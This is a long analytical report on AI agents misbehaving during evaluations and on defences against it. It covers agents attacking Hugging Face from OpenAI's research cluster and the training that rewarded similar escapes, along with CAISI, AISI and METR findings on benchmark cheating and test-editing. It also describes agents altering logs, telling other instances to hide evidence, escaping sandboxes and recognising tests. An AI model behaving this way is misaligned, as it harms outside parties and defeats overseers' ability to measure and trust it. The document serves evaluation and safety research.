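OpenAI has made half of the comparison needed for attribution. After the incident, it built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its assigned targets during ExploitGym. It then replaced the light, generic instructions used in its research tests with the harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding product, though elsewhere in the same report it names ChatGPT's harness. In preliminary experiments with this change, the rate of such attacks could fall below 1% of the baseline.

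The figure means that the rate fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. If agents had attacked infrastructure in 10% of runs before, they would now do so in fewer than 0.1%. The drop resembles what happened when Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 an explicit prohibition. Much of the harm apparently depended on how OpenAI had set up and instructed the agents.

This figure is limited evidence. OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and by July 25 it had shut down the model behind most of the attack. It also doesn't report how often the agents still solved their tasks. If the production instructions made them reluctant to attack anything, the agents would leave other people's infrastructure alone, but they would also be useless for measuring attack skills.

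A hundredfold reduction might not have protected Hugging Face either. Applied evenly to the 700 attackers, it would have left about seven. One agent found both the credentials and the first way in, and another was the first to run commands on the servers. Because the agents shared a message board, each could use what the others found.

For the other half of the comparison, an evaluator would put a different model into the original environment. OpenAI's tests included several models, and nearly all the agents in the attack ran on one of them. But OpenAI hasn't published how many runs each model had or how long they lasted, so outsiders can't work out how often each model joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol may have made up 5% of the attackers because it was more careful, or because OpenAI ran it less. The Sol agents on the board could also copy what the others had found.

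The agents' own reasoning is stronger evidence against the model than anything in Irregular's tests. METR and Redwood ran automated classifiers over samples of 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether the agents understood that they were doing something unintended. Agents often wrote that they were, and the investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was part of the task. A false description of their environment therefore can't excuse these agents. One agent declined to take part after recognising the activity as malicious. Another kept using the stolen access but refused to delete or restart servers. In a third case, ethical concerns stopped the agents from emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, even though they were breaking into the company's servers.

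### Where the model learned it

OpenAI reviewed how the models involved were trained and found that the training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the environment that held the original, copied the library and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the time directly, which was also rewarded.

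During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly tried to probe the surrounding infrastructure. Unauthorised contact between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this happened because it trained agents to work together through an official collaboration tool, and they generalised that behaviour to whatever shared storage they could find.

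This is good evidence that the behaviour grew during training, but only suggestive evidence about why. OpenAI found the trend with monitors adjusted in hindsight to catch this kind of behaviour. To show that the rewards caused it, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without them and put it through the same test. OpenAI says that rewarding the probing "may have contributed" to similar behaviour in the tests. It is more confident about the message board, saying that reinforcement during training likely made the idea more obvious to the agents.

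If the explanation is right, faults in the environment are harder to separate from faults in the model. The research model trained while the package service was open and the first message board existed. By July, it may have learned a habit from a fault in its training environment in May. Responders could quickly erase the board, but doing so wouldn't remove what the model had learned from having it.

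OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That seems too generous. The combination may have been unexpected, but the separate causes had been visible to OpenAI for weeks. ExploitGym's creators had warned about impossible tasks, OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and chosen the long budgets, and one of its teams had seen signs of the message board in May.

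As in AISI's test, closing the path to the internet would have protected outsiders from any model, so the harm could not have happened unless the environment left that path open.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first removed the package service from its research environment and disabled ExploitGym. It locked away the research model and delayed some of its largest training runs. High-risk runs are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service, but they can use cached web content when a task needs it. Each must run inside a virtual machine, with one set of network controls around the machine and a second, independent set around the whole cluster. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the services that agents can still reach.

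These measures address the actual route out. The second set of controls is valuable because it should still hold when agents take over a service inside the first. To do so, it needs its own credentials and administrators. Otherwise, agents could use one stolen credential to get past both sets.

OpenAI also expanded the automated monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, aiming to cover every run in which a model has tools. It wants alerts to reach staff within 30 minutes. It claims its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, since these agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI built the monitor after it knew what to look for.

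In June the test continued even after an alert arrived and staff understood much of what was going on, so detection wasn't the only failure. The more important change may therefore be a new rule that OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This reverses the default on June 27, when the test would keep running unless someone had a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also building a way to end runs automatically when nobody answers an alert.

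The new monitoring covers training as well as tests. The notes and the first escapes of May came from training runs. The events of late June and July came from tests, as did AISI's incident less than a week after OpenAI's last alert. A policy that applied only to tests would not have covered the first month and a half, when the agents would have been easiest to stop.

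## Agents that obtain a score without doing the task

Hugging Face noticed the intruders because they were inside its servers. An agent that passes a test by copying the answer from a public web page harms nobody outside the evaluation, so nobody complains. The pass looks like any other, so the evaluator may credit the agent with an ability it doesn't have.

An agent can pass a test without doing the task by finding a published answer, such as a walkthrough that a contestant posted after a hacking competition. It can also exploit a weak scorer. If the scorer checks only whether a server has stopped responding, the agent can overload the server instead of exploiting the vulnerability the task was meant to test. The agent can also alter the transcript of its run, for example by deleting the lines that show where it got the answer. An evaluator with an accurate transcript can correct the score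 later if the agent copied an answer or exploited the scorer, but may be unable to if the agent altered the transcript.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI models, calls all of this cheating if it makes the measurement invalid. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote CAISI's overview of the problem, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it. Under this definition, the agent's intentions don't matter. An agent that looks up the flag when the instructions don't forbid it has broken no rule, but the evaluator still hasn't learned whether the agent could solve the puzzle.

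### CAISI's search of old transcripts

In December 2025, CAISI published the results of a search for cheating in transcripts from tests it had run for other purposes. There were too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a tool that uses AI models to review them. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, the tool gives three different models the same material: the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10 that a particular kind of cheating occurred and cites the relevant messages. The tool averages the three scores, and CAISI counted cases averaging at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

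CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that automated reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution. Designers of capture-the-flag tasks hide flags in odd places, so a legitimate solution can look like a shortcut to a reviewer without that information. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much and reduced the false alarms over time, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case that the tool missed.

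The search covered three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the agent had to do | How some agents passed without doing it | Share of runs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve 40 security puzzles from past competitions | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software (498 tasks) | Looked up a later version of the code, which contained the fix | 0.1% |
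| SWE-bench Verified | The same | Removed a check from the code, or added code that served only the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Exploit a known weakness on a server (15 tasks) | Caused the required effect by other means, such as overloading the server | 4.8% |

The first three rates are low partly because they are averages over many models. On SWE-bench Verified, five models attempted each task once. CAISI traced all seven false passes to two OpenAI models. o3 looked up newer code in two tasks, and o4-mini got past the tests in five. o4-mini's own rate was therefore 1%. That would hardly change its overall score, but averaging would also hide a model that cheated much more.

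In CVE-Bench, at least five models found false solutions, and several of them found the same loopholes in the same few tasks. The overall cheating rate was 4.8%, but if all the cheating fell on three of the 15 tasks, and every task had the same number of runs, the rate on those three would be 24%. Cheating can also affect a score more than the 4.8% rate suggests. If a model passes 20% of its runs, and 4.8 of those percentage points come from cheating, about a quarter of its successes are false.

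These shared loopholes suggest that the environment was at fault, and CAISI's instructions were also partly to blame. CAISI didn't forbid agents from looking up flags on Cybench or require them to use the named weakness on CVE-Bench. One rule was too strict because it forbade looking up any more information about the weakness, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. An agent that strictly obeyed this rule would have been at a disadvantage against one that ignored it.

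However, all five models had internet access on SWE-bench Verified, and CAISI found only o3 using it to copy a fix. This suggests that the model matters too, though two cases are weak evidence.

Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model guessed at the flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited the tests that would judge their work. This never helped them, because the scoring system restores the original tests before running them. The low rates in the table therefore reflect the controls as much as the agents' restraint.

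Published answers can also affect scores far more than they did on Cybench. CAISI's *Background* cites a study in which Scale AI found models looking up the answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, where many of those benchmarks are stored, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

CAISI now runs coding tests offline. In security tests, agents can install software packages and visit a short list of approved sites. While reviewing its set-up, CAISI learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they had been running SWE-bench Verified without internet access. The benchmark's documentation was unclear about whether agents should have access, so two evaluators could have published different scores for the same model without knowing why.

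### Attempts in AISI's security tests

In July 2026, AISI published a similar analysis of its own capture-the-flag tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI counted every attempt to cheat, including those that failed, so its rates are not comparable with CAISI's, which cover only runs where cheating produced a pass.

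All five models in the analysis tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs for each model. If those runs were independent, the true rate would plausibly be between 11% and 18% for GPT-5.4 and between 6% and 11% for Mythos Preview. The difference between those two models is probably real, but the rates for the three OpenAI models are too close to rank them.

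The methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI used an AI monitor to find these attempts and tested it against cases that people had already identified. The monitor misses some attempts, so these rates are also lower bounds.

AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that training methods matter more. This seems to conflict with a study that CAISI describes, in which more capable models generally cheated more. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks for the study, and some leading models cheated in most cases.

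Both findings could be right. On an impossible task, any pass must come from cheating, and an honest agent has to give up. On a solvable task, a stronger agent has less need for a shortcut, which could hide a greater willingness to take one. Comparing strong and weak models only on tasks that neither can solve would help separate willingness from need. Five models from two companies are too few to establish a trend or rule one out.

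AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They didn't consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was permitted, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

Reading a model's written reasoning was not a reliable way to detect cheating either. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model determines when to write any. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would therefore miss many cases that are visible in the actions.

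The worst case occurred in a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The agent wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure. AISI published this analysis only days before it began the test in which agents attacked myNetwork, so it had already seen what an agent might do when given an impossible task and an open internet connection.

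AISI has people review transcripts for its published capability results, and it says that to the best of its knowledge cheating has not inflated those results. Human review is a stronger safeguard than asking the model, but it can't rule out cheating that the reviewers didn't recognise, and it takes time that an evaluator may not have shortly before a release. CAISI and AISI have since worked with other evaluators on a joint paper about building and checking transcript-review tools, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

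### One model, three time horizons

Evaluators who detect cheating must still decide how to score it. In METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on June 26, the choice of scoring rule changed the main result more than twentyfold.

METR measures an agent's time horizon. This is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. It says nothing directly about how long the agent itself takes. METR (2026) explained the calculation in March. The agent attempts about 230 tasks several times each, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results:

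p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β describes how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the passes and failures.

Few of the tasks are very long, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. If an agent still passes more than half its attempts at the longest tasks, the curve hasn't fallen to 50%, so METR has to extend it beyond the data to find h.

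Suppose an agent passes 80% of its runs on two-hour tasks without cheating. In ten runs on 16-hour tasks, it passes four honestly, passes three by cheating and fails three. A curve with two unknowns can fit both success rates exactly, so we can calculate h under each rule.

| The three cheating runs count as | Success on 16-hour tasks | β | Time horizon h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0.86 | 10 hours |
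| Nothing (discarded) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 0.53 | 28 hours |
| Successes | 7 of 10 (70%) | 0.26 | 420 hours |

Only three runs changed, but the horizon rose from 10 hours to 420. When cheating counts as failure, the curve crosses 50% between the two task lengths, so there are data on both sides of that point. Under the other two rules, the curve crosses 50% beyond the longest task. It is also flatter, so it reaches 50% only at a much longer task length.

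METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the 11.3-hour figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both earlier models.

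Discarding these runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because METR had no data left for several of the long tasks needed to show where the curve comes down.

Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that the agent would have failed every time without cheating, which is too harsh if it took shortcuts on tasks it could have solved. Discarding them assumes that its honest attempts would have gone about as well as the remaining runs. That is too generous if agents cheat mostly when they are stuck, as the impossible tasks at OpenAI and AISI suggest they often do. Counting them as successes measures how well the agent can get a pass by any means.

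If GPT-5.6 Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, its real ability is probably closer to 11.3 hours than to 71. But 11.3 hours isn't a firm minimum, because METR may have missed some cheating and counted it as honest work. METR normally flags suspicious runs using AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

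Time horizons were imprecise even before this. In January, one of the method's main developers wrote for METR (2026) that the error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and were wider for the newest models. In March, METR found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. These choices all had much smaller effects than the cheating rule had on GPT-5.6 Sol.

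METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the three are far above that. It still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It did not believe the model could fully automate AI research or reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement.

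This judgement rested on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The judgement may well be right, but METR's own main test contributed little to it. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

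METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness, which suggests that the model itself is a cause. METR also says that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect the rate. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated about as often as two older OpenAI models, so its unusually high rate at METR may depend partly on METR's tasks.

METR thought OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too, because the model cheated fairly openly and OpenAI had detected and shared other incidents. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

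The first part of this argument soon looked weaker. On the day METR published it, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of the package service that they later used to reach Hugging Face. METR had praised OpenAI's monitoring of models in internal use. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring of written reasoning had focused more on employees' use of coding agents than on research runs like these, so good detection in one part of the company was weak evidence of good detection in another.

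### Altering the record

METR could calculate three results because its transcripts showed which runs involved cheating. If the transcripts had been falsified, METR might have counted those runs as honest successes without knowing it had a choice about how to count them.

When OpenAI reviewed the tests behind the Hugging Face intrusion, it found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs so that the automated scorer would not detect that they had got the flag by cheating. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors used. It also found little sign that the models were trying to mislead human reviewers.

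This is good evidence that OpenAI kept its logs out of the agents' reach, but weaker evidence about how often agents try to alter them. OpenAI says the models were highly explicit about these attempts in their written reasoning, but that reasoning was also one of the main things it searched. An attempt that the model never wrote about would have been harder to find, and AISI's results suggest that models often don't write about their cheating. A successful alteration would be even harder to find.

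An agent can also interfere with the evidence by influencing whoever reports it. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An evaluator who uses one AI model to check another should therefore consider whether the model being checked can send messages to the one checking it.

### Damage without an attack

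Agents that look for answers can also break the machines that run the test. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One unit of DSec, with about 160 machines, starts around 3 million sandboxes a day and has run over 380,000 at once.

DeepSeek's agents looked for answers in places they weren't meant to use. Inside the sandbox, they searched the platform's own files and logs for leftover solutions and tried to forge user requests. Outside it, they looked for reachable copies of public software and installed newer releases that might already contain the code they had to write. Like CAISI, the researchers conclude that checking only the final output can't reliably show whether an agent solved the task as intended.

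DeepSeek responded by restricting which files and communication channels an agent could use. One agent tried to get around the restriction with a low-level file operation, which corrupted the file system's internal records and forced the file system to shut down. The agent was presumably looking for an answer, and damaging the storage would not have helped it, but the damage was the same as if it had been intentional.

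Other failures involved no cheating. One agent searched every file on its machine, including special system files, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Another was supposed to attack a separate practice machine but ran the commands in its own container by mistake and crashed its own kernel. A third started a command that prints text endlessly. The platform was saving all output for users to read later, and the text took up tens of gigabytes of storage.

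A monitor that looks for malicious behaviour would probably not have flagged the file search or the endless text, since both commands are harmless in most settings. A limit on saved output would have contained the endless text, and a separate kernel for each sandbox would have contained the crashes. On DSec, ordinary containers share a kernel with their host machine, which can hold up to 3,200 of them, so a single crash could interrupt thousands of unrelated runs. Small virtual machines with their own kernels are safer, but they use more memory and start more slowly, and at most 800 fit on one machine.

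DeepSeek's controls now restrict files and channels even for an agent with administrator rights inside its sandbox, and each task has its own list of permitted network destinations. The researchers say the controls address only part of the problem and don't protect against kernel bugs. They don't report how often any of the misbehaviour occurred. Their experiments measure the platform's speed and resource use, not how much cheating the controls prevent.

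Damaged infrastructure can also corrupt evidence, usually by making agents look weaker. Suppose an agent would pass 60% of 1,000 runs, but a crash caused by another agent ends 100 of them early. If the scorer records those as failures, the result drops to about 54%. Discarding the interrupted runs is fairer than discarding runs in which the agent cheated, because this agent did not cause the interruption. But it is better to repeat the interrupted runs, because long runs are more likely to be in progress when a machine crashes, and discarding them may again remove mostly the long tasks that are most informative about a strong agent.

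## Protecting the score from the agent: the BenchShield proposal

CAISI and METR looked for cheating after their tests ended. An evaluator can also build the test so that the agent can't access the score, and keep records that show whether it tried.

The basic precaution is to run the scorer somewhere the agent can't write to, but not every benchmark does this. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), which introduces an auditing tool called BenchJack, describes a coding benchmark in which the agent and the scorer take turns in the same sandbox. The agent can write to the folder that the system later reads the score from.

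*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) proposes running the agent and the scorer in separate environments with one channel between them, and letting only the scorer declare a pass. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) warns, however, that if the list of files sent to the scorer is too broad, it can include tampered files along with the agent's work.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system meant to protect the whole path from the task's setup to the published score. The system also collects evidence at each point where the agent could have influenced the result.

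### The agent as the adversary

BenchShield's threat model treats the agent under test, and any untrusted code it runs, as the adversary. The agent may issue any command, edit files, adapt to feedback, and exploit mistakes in the task or in the software that runs the task. Its motive doesn't matter, so the threat model also covers an agent that spoils a score while trying to be helpful.

A trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a system's guarantees to hold. For a locked study, it would be the door, its lock and whoever keeps the key. BenchShield's base consists of the host machine, its operating system and container software, and five components of BenchShield itself. The scorer is trusted only inside its own area and on inputs that BenchShield has checked. AI models help interpret the evidence, but they are outside the base. They can add a label to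 a run but can't delete or change a recorded event.

### One task, two runs

Terminal-Bench 3, a public benchmark for agents that use a command line, includes a small data-processing task. The agent receives a telecom company's billing records and must work out which ones belong to the same customer. It submits one file that groups the records by customer, and a program compares these groups with the correct ones. The correct groups are supposed to be hidden, but a copy was available in the task's public code repository.

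Two agents scored 1.00: one wrote a program that worked out the groups from the records, and the other downloaded the published answers and converted them to the required format.

Before a run, BenchShield's binding validator checks a description of the task that states who may use what. In this task, the agent may read the billing records, but only the scorer may use the correct groups. The agent may use the internet but not the published answers, and only the file of groups may pass to the scorer. BenchShield drafts this description from the task's files, and a person fills in what the software can't infer. It then traces where information and control could flow, so it can warn about a route to the answers.

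The lifecycle enforcer follows the run through setup, the agent's work, the handover of files, scoring, collection of the score, and the release of logs or feedback. It checks six conditions:

- The agent doesn't see information reserved for the scorer.
- The agent doesn't change anything that belongs to the scorer.
- Only declared files pass from the agent to the scorer.
- The reported score comes from the scorer.
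- A crash, a timeout or garbled output never counts as a pass.
- Logs, feedback and leftovers from one run don't reveal protected information or contaminate the next.

A seventh condition is that a pass means the agent did the intended task. Software can't enforce this, so BenchShield records it as a question for review. For the billing task, the question is whether the agent inferred the groups from the records or copied them.

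The evidence recorder gets the agent's commands from its tool calls. It also collects facts from the host that a transcript often lacks, such as which files reached the scorer and where the score came from. For the copying agent, the record would include the download.

The outcome isolator runs the scorer separately and gives it only the file of groups. Neither run looks wrong at this stage, because both files have the right format and pass all ten tests.

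Finally, the claim engine issues one of four verdicts. The verdict appears beside the score and doesn't change it.

| Verdict | What the evidence supports | Example from the billing task |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | The run satisfied the checks, and the required evidence is there | The published answers are out of reach and the agent keeps to the rules |
| VectorExposed | A route to a false score existed, with no sign that the agent used it | The agent that worked from the records |
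| AgentViolation | The agent used a forbidden route, or tried to | The agent that copied the answers |
| Inconclusive | Evidence is missing or contradictory | A run whose network record was lost |

An agent can receive AgentViolation for a failed attempt, so that verdict doesn't prove that the score is false. A task marked VectorExposed still needs fixing, even if the agent behaved honestly. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found that several agents completed tasks honestly even though shortcuts were open, but it argues that a benchmark can't rely on current agents to avoid them. The honest agent's score on the billing task may be valid, but the evaluator should still close the route before testing the next model.

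### What the formal model proves

The researchers described the lifecycle in TLA+, a language for specifying systems precisely enough that software can check them. The model has a finite number of states, so a program called TLC can examine them all. If S is the set of states that the model can reach under safe settings, and C₁ to C₆ are the six conditions, TLC checks that

C₁(s) ∧ C₂(s) ∧ … ∧ C₆(s) holds for every s in S.

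TLC also checks that an honest run can still finish, since a model that blocked everything would satisfy all six conditions. When the researchers switch off a protection, TLC should find a violation.

This proof applies only to the formal model. It assumes that the real containers enforce their restrictions, that the task description is right, and that the recorder reports the events that matter. The model also treats a submitted file as a single object, so it can't represent a harmful instruction hidden inside a file that the agent was allowed to submit.

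### How well it worked

Zheng and colleagues selected 456 transcripts from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. Three people reviewed each transcript, and they found cheating in 314 (69%). This is not an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the researchers chose which transcripts to include, and in some of them someone had deliberately elicited an exploit. The first attempt to cheat typically came 60% of the way through the run, after legitimate work, so checking only the starting conditions would miss it.

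The researchers first tested whether BenchShield could find the known routes from the task files alone. Over five tries, it found the complete route for 77% of the exploits on Terminal-Bench 3, 88% on SkillsBench and 100% on ClawsBench. BenchJack found 23%, 25% and 94%. In a single try on Terminal-Bench 3, BenchShield averaged 66%. BenchShield cost about $2 per task, compared with $2 to $6 for BenchJack.

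BenchShield looks clearly better at finding these routes, but the comparison doesn't include false warnings. BenchShield flagged more kinds of problem per task than BenchJack, so part of its lead may come from warning more often. BenchJack also ran with its exploit generator turned off, and the researchers had to translate its findings into BenchShield's categories.

The researchers then tested whether BenchShield could tell an open route from one that an agent had used. They tried to run each of 60 tasks in three ways, but 36 of the 180 planned runs were impossible.

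| Kind of run | Runs | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own solution, under strict settings | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest agent, with a route open | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replay of a recorded exploit | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

The paper reports 96% accuracy, based on the 126 runs that received a definite verdict, of which BenchShield judged 121 correctly. Across all 144 runs, it was right in 84%. It never marked an exploit as Checked, which is the most important result for an evaluator who wants to rely on that verdict.

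Accusations of cheating need more caution. BenchShield wrongly flagged 3 of the 40 honest agents (7.5%) that had an open route and received a definite verdict. If 100 in 1,000 agents cheated, which is close to the rate of attempts that AISI found, and every task had an open route, BenchShield would correctly flag about 96 agents and wrongly flag about 68. About four in ten flags would then be false. The 7.5% figure is based on only three errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 20%. Someone should read the flagged runs, as CAISI's staff did, before the evaluator reports them as cheating.

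The paper contrasts its 96% accuracy with the 36% accuracy of an AI model that saw only the task, the transcript and the result. The 36% is strangely low, since reversing all the model's answers would have made it right 64% of the time. The model may have used a different definition of cheating from the reviewers. It also lacked the intended solution, which had helped CAISI's automated reviewers. So the gap probably overstates how much the host's records add.

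BenchShield's structural checks need no AI model and take under two minutes. The full analysis with AI auditors costs $5 to $10 per run. AISI's long security runs cost about $10 each, so auditing them this way would add 50% to 100% to their cost.

The researchers also estimated how much ordinary isolation would help. For each of the first four conditions, running the scorer in a separate environment would close the route in 82–95% of the exposed tasks. Blocking the internet would close only about 2%, because most of the exploits were local. Blocking the internet would have protected outsiders in the 2026 incidents, but protecting the score requires isolating the scorer. These estimates come from tracing recorded exploits, though, and an agent may look for another route if one is closed.

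### If the agent breaks the host

An agent that took control of the host could switch off the recorder or edit its stored records, and a doctored run might then come out as Checked. The experiments don't test this. The exploits were replays of runs made outside BenchShield, so those agents had no chance to adapt to it, although the threat model includes agents that adapt.

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents could escape from containers with known weaknesses. They placed each container inside a virtual machine so that an escape would do no harm. Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half its attempts. Mythos Preview, announced less than five months later, solved all 18 tasks at least once in five tries. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox became unresponsive, typically because the agent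 had crashed it.

The researchers had planted the weaknesses, so this doesn't show that Mythos Preview could escape from a well-maintained container. But agents also found four routes that the researchers hadn't intended. Two of them used default credentials in the virtual machine, so the outer layer had faults too, even in a study designed around containment. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default.

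The BenchShield paper describes an agent that got past its sandbox's restrictions. The service that manages the sandbox accepted commands from inside it without checking who sent them. The agent used this service to place an answer in a folder it wasn't allowed to write to. The scorer rejected the answer, so the score stayed at zero. BenchShield's check of the task files couldn't have found this route, because the service was part of the surrounding infrastructure and didn't appear in those files.

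Ordinary containers on a shared host are too weak to support BenchShield's guarantees against agents as capable as those that took over OpenAI's research cluster. It would be safer to confine the agent to a virtual machine and keep the recorder and scorer on a different computer, so that escaping from a container would not be enough to alter the evidence.

In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue that a test environment must be more secure than the target inside it, because otherwise breaking the environment may be the easier way to pass. They suggest spending a set budget, such as $10,000, on agents that attack the environment, and treating it as secure if they fail. This would directly test BenchShield's main assumption, provided the attackers are at least as capable as the agent to be tested. They also recommend hiding random values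 where an honest agent has no reason to look, so that an answer containing one shows that the agent looked there.

### A protected scorer can still measure the wrong thing

In another of the paper's cases, an agent had to write a program that plans walking, running and jumping movements for a simulated robot. When the scorer ran the program, the program changed the scorer's model of the robot, making the robot almost weightless so that nearly any movement would pass. The submission was a permitted file, and the agent never touched the robot model during its run. The evaluation lacked a copy of the model that submitted programs couldn't change.

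None of the six structural checks attributed this to the agent, but an AI auditor did after reading the program and its edit history. According to the paper, failures of meaning like this one are the largest class of real cheating. The formal proof doesn't cover verdicts on this class, which depend on the judgement of AI models outside the trusted base.

Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that BenchShield doesn't show that a scorer fully captures what people want. Suppose a coding test checks only whether a payment program calculates totals correctly. An honest agent could fix the totals, break the refunds and receive both a pass and a Checked verdict. The records would be accurate, but a customer who relied on the score would have a broken program.

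### Records that outsiders can check

BenchShield's structural checker always gives the same verdict on the same evidence, so an outsider with the evidence can repeat the check. But the outsider still has to trust that the evaluator's host recorded the run truthfully and that nobody changed the record later.

A common way to reveal later changes is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data change. If rₙ is the nth entry in the record and H calculates the fingerprint, then

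hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ).

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing an early entry makes the later fingerprints wrong. But someone who controls the whole record can replace it and recalculate every fingerprint. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for investment agents, acknowledges this limitation in its own chain.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) addresses this with a digital signature, a trusted timestamp and a log that only accepts additions. The system detected all three kinds of tampering in its tests. But whoever holds the signing key can still sign a false record, and no later check would reveal it. The records were also incomplete, covering on average about 65% of the kinds of evidence each test scenario was supposed to produce. The design lets outsiders verify a record with standard tools, but none has tried yet.

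In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) try to remove the need to trust the evaluator's machine by running the model and the test inside a protected area of the processor. This area encrypts its memory and signs a statement of which model and test produced the result. Outsiders then have to trust the hardware's maker instead.

This protection is expensive. The paper says the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as using a graphics processor, but its own prices ($5.80 against $0.12 per 100,000 tokens) imply about 48 times. The researchers expect suitable graphics processors to cut the overhead to about five times. The prototype ran a small Llama model on three question-and-answer style benchmarks and did not test agents. An evaluator could save money by protecting only the scorer and the recorder, but the signed statement would no longer prove which model took the test.

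## Agents that recognise a test: lessons from malware analysis

During a safety test, Claude Mythos 5 came across a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, which a machine was due to dispense that afternoon with no pharmacist on duty. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the model described this in its reasoning as "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be. It decided to alert someone rather than intervene itself.

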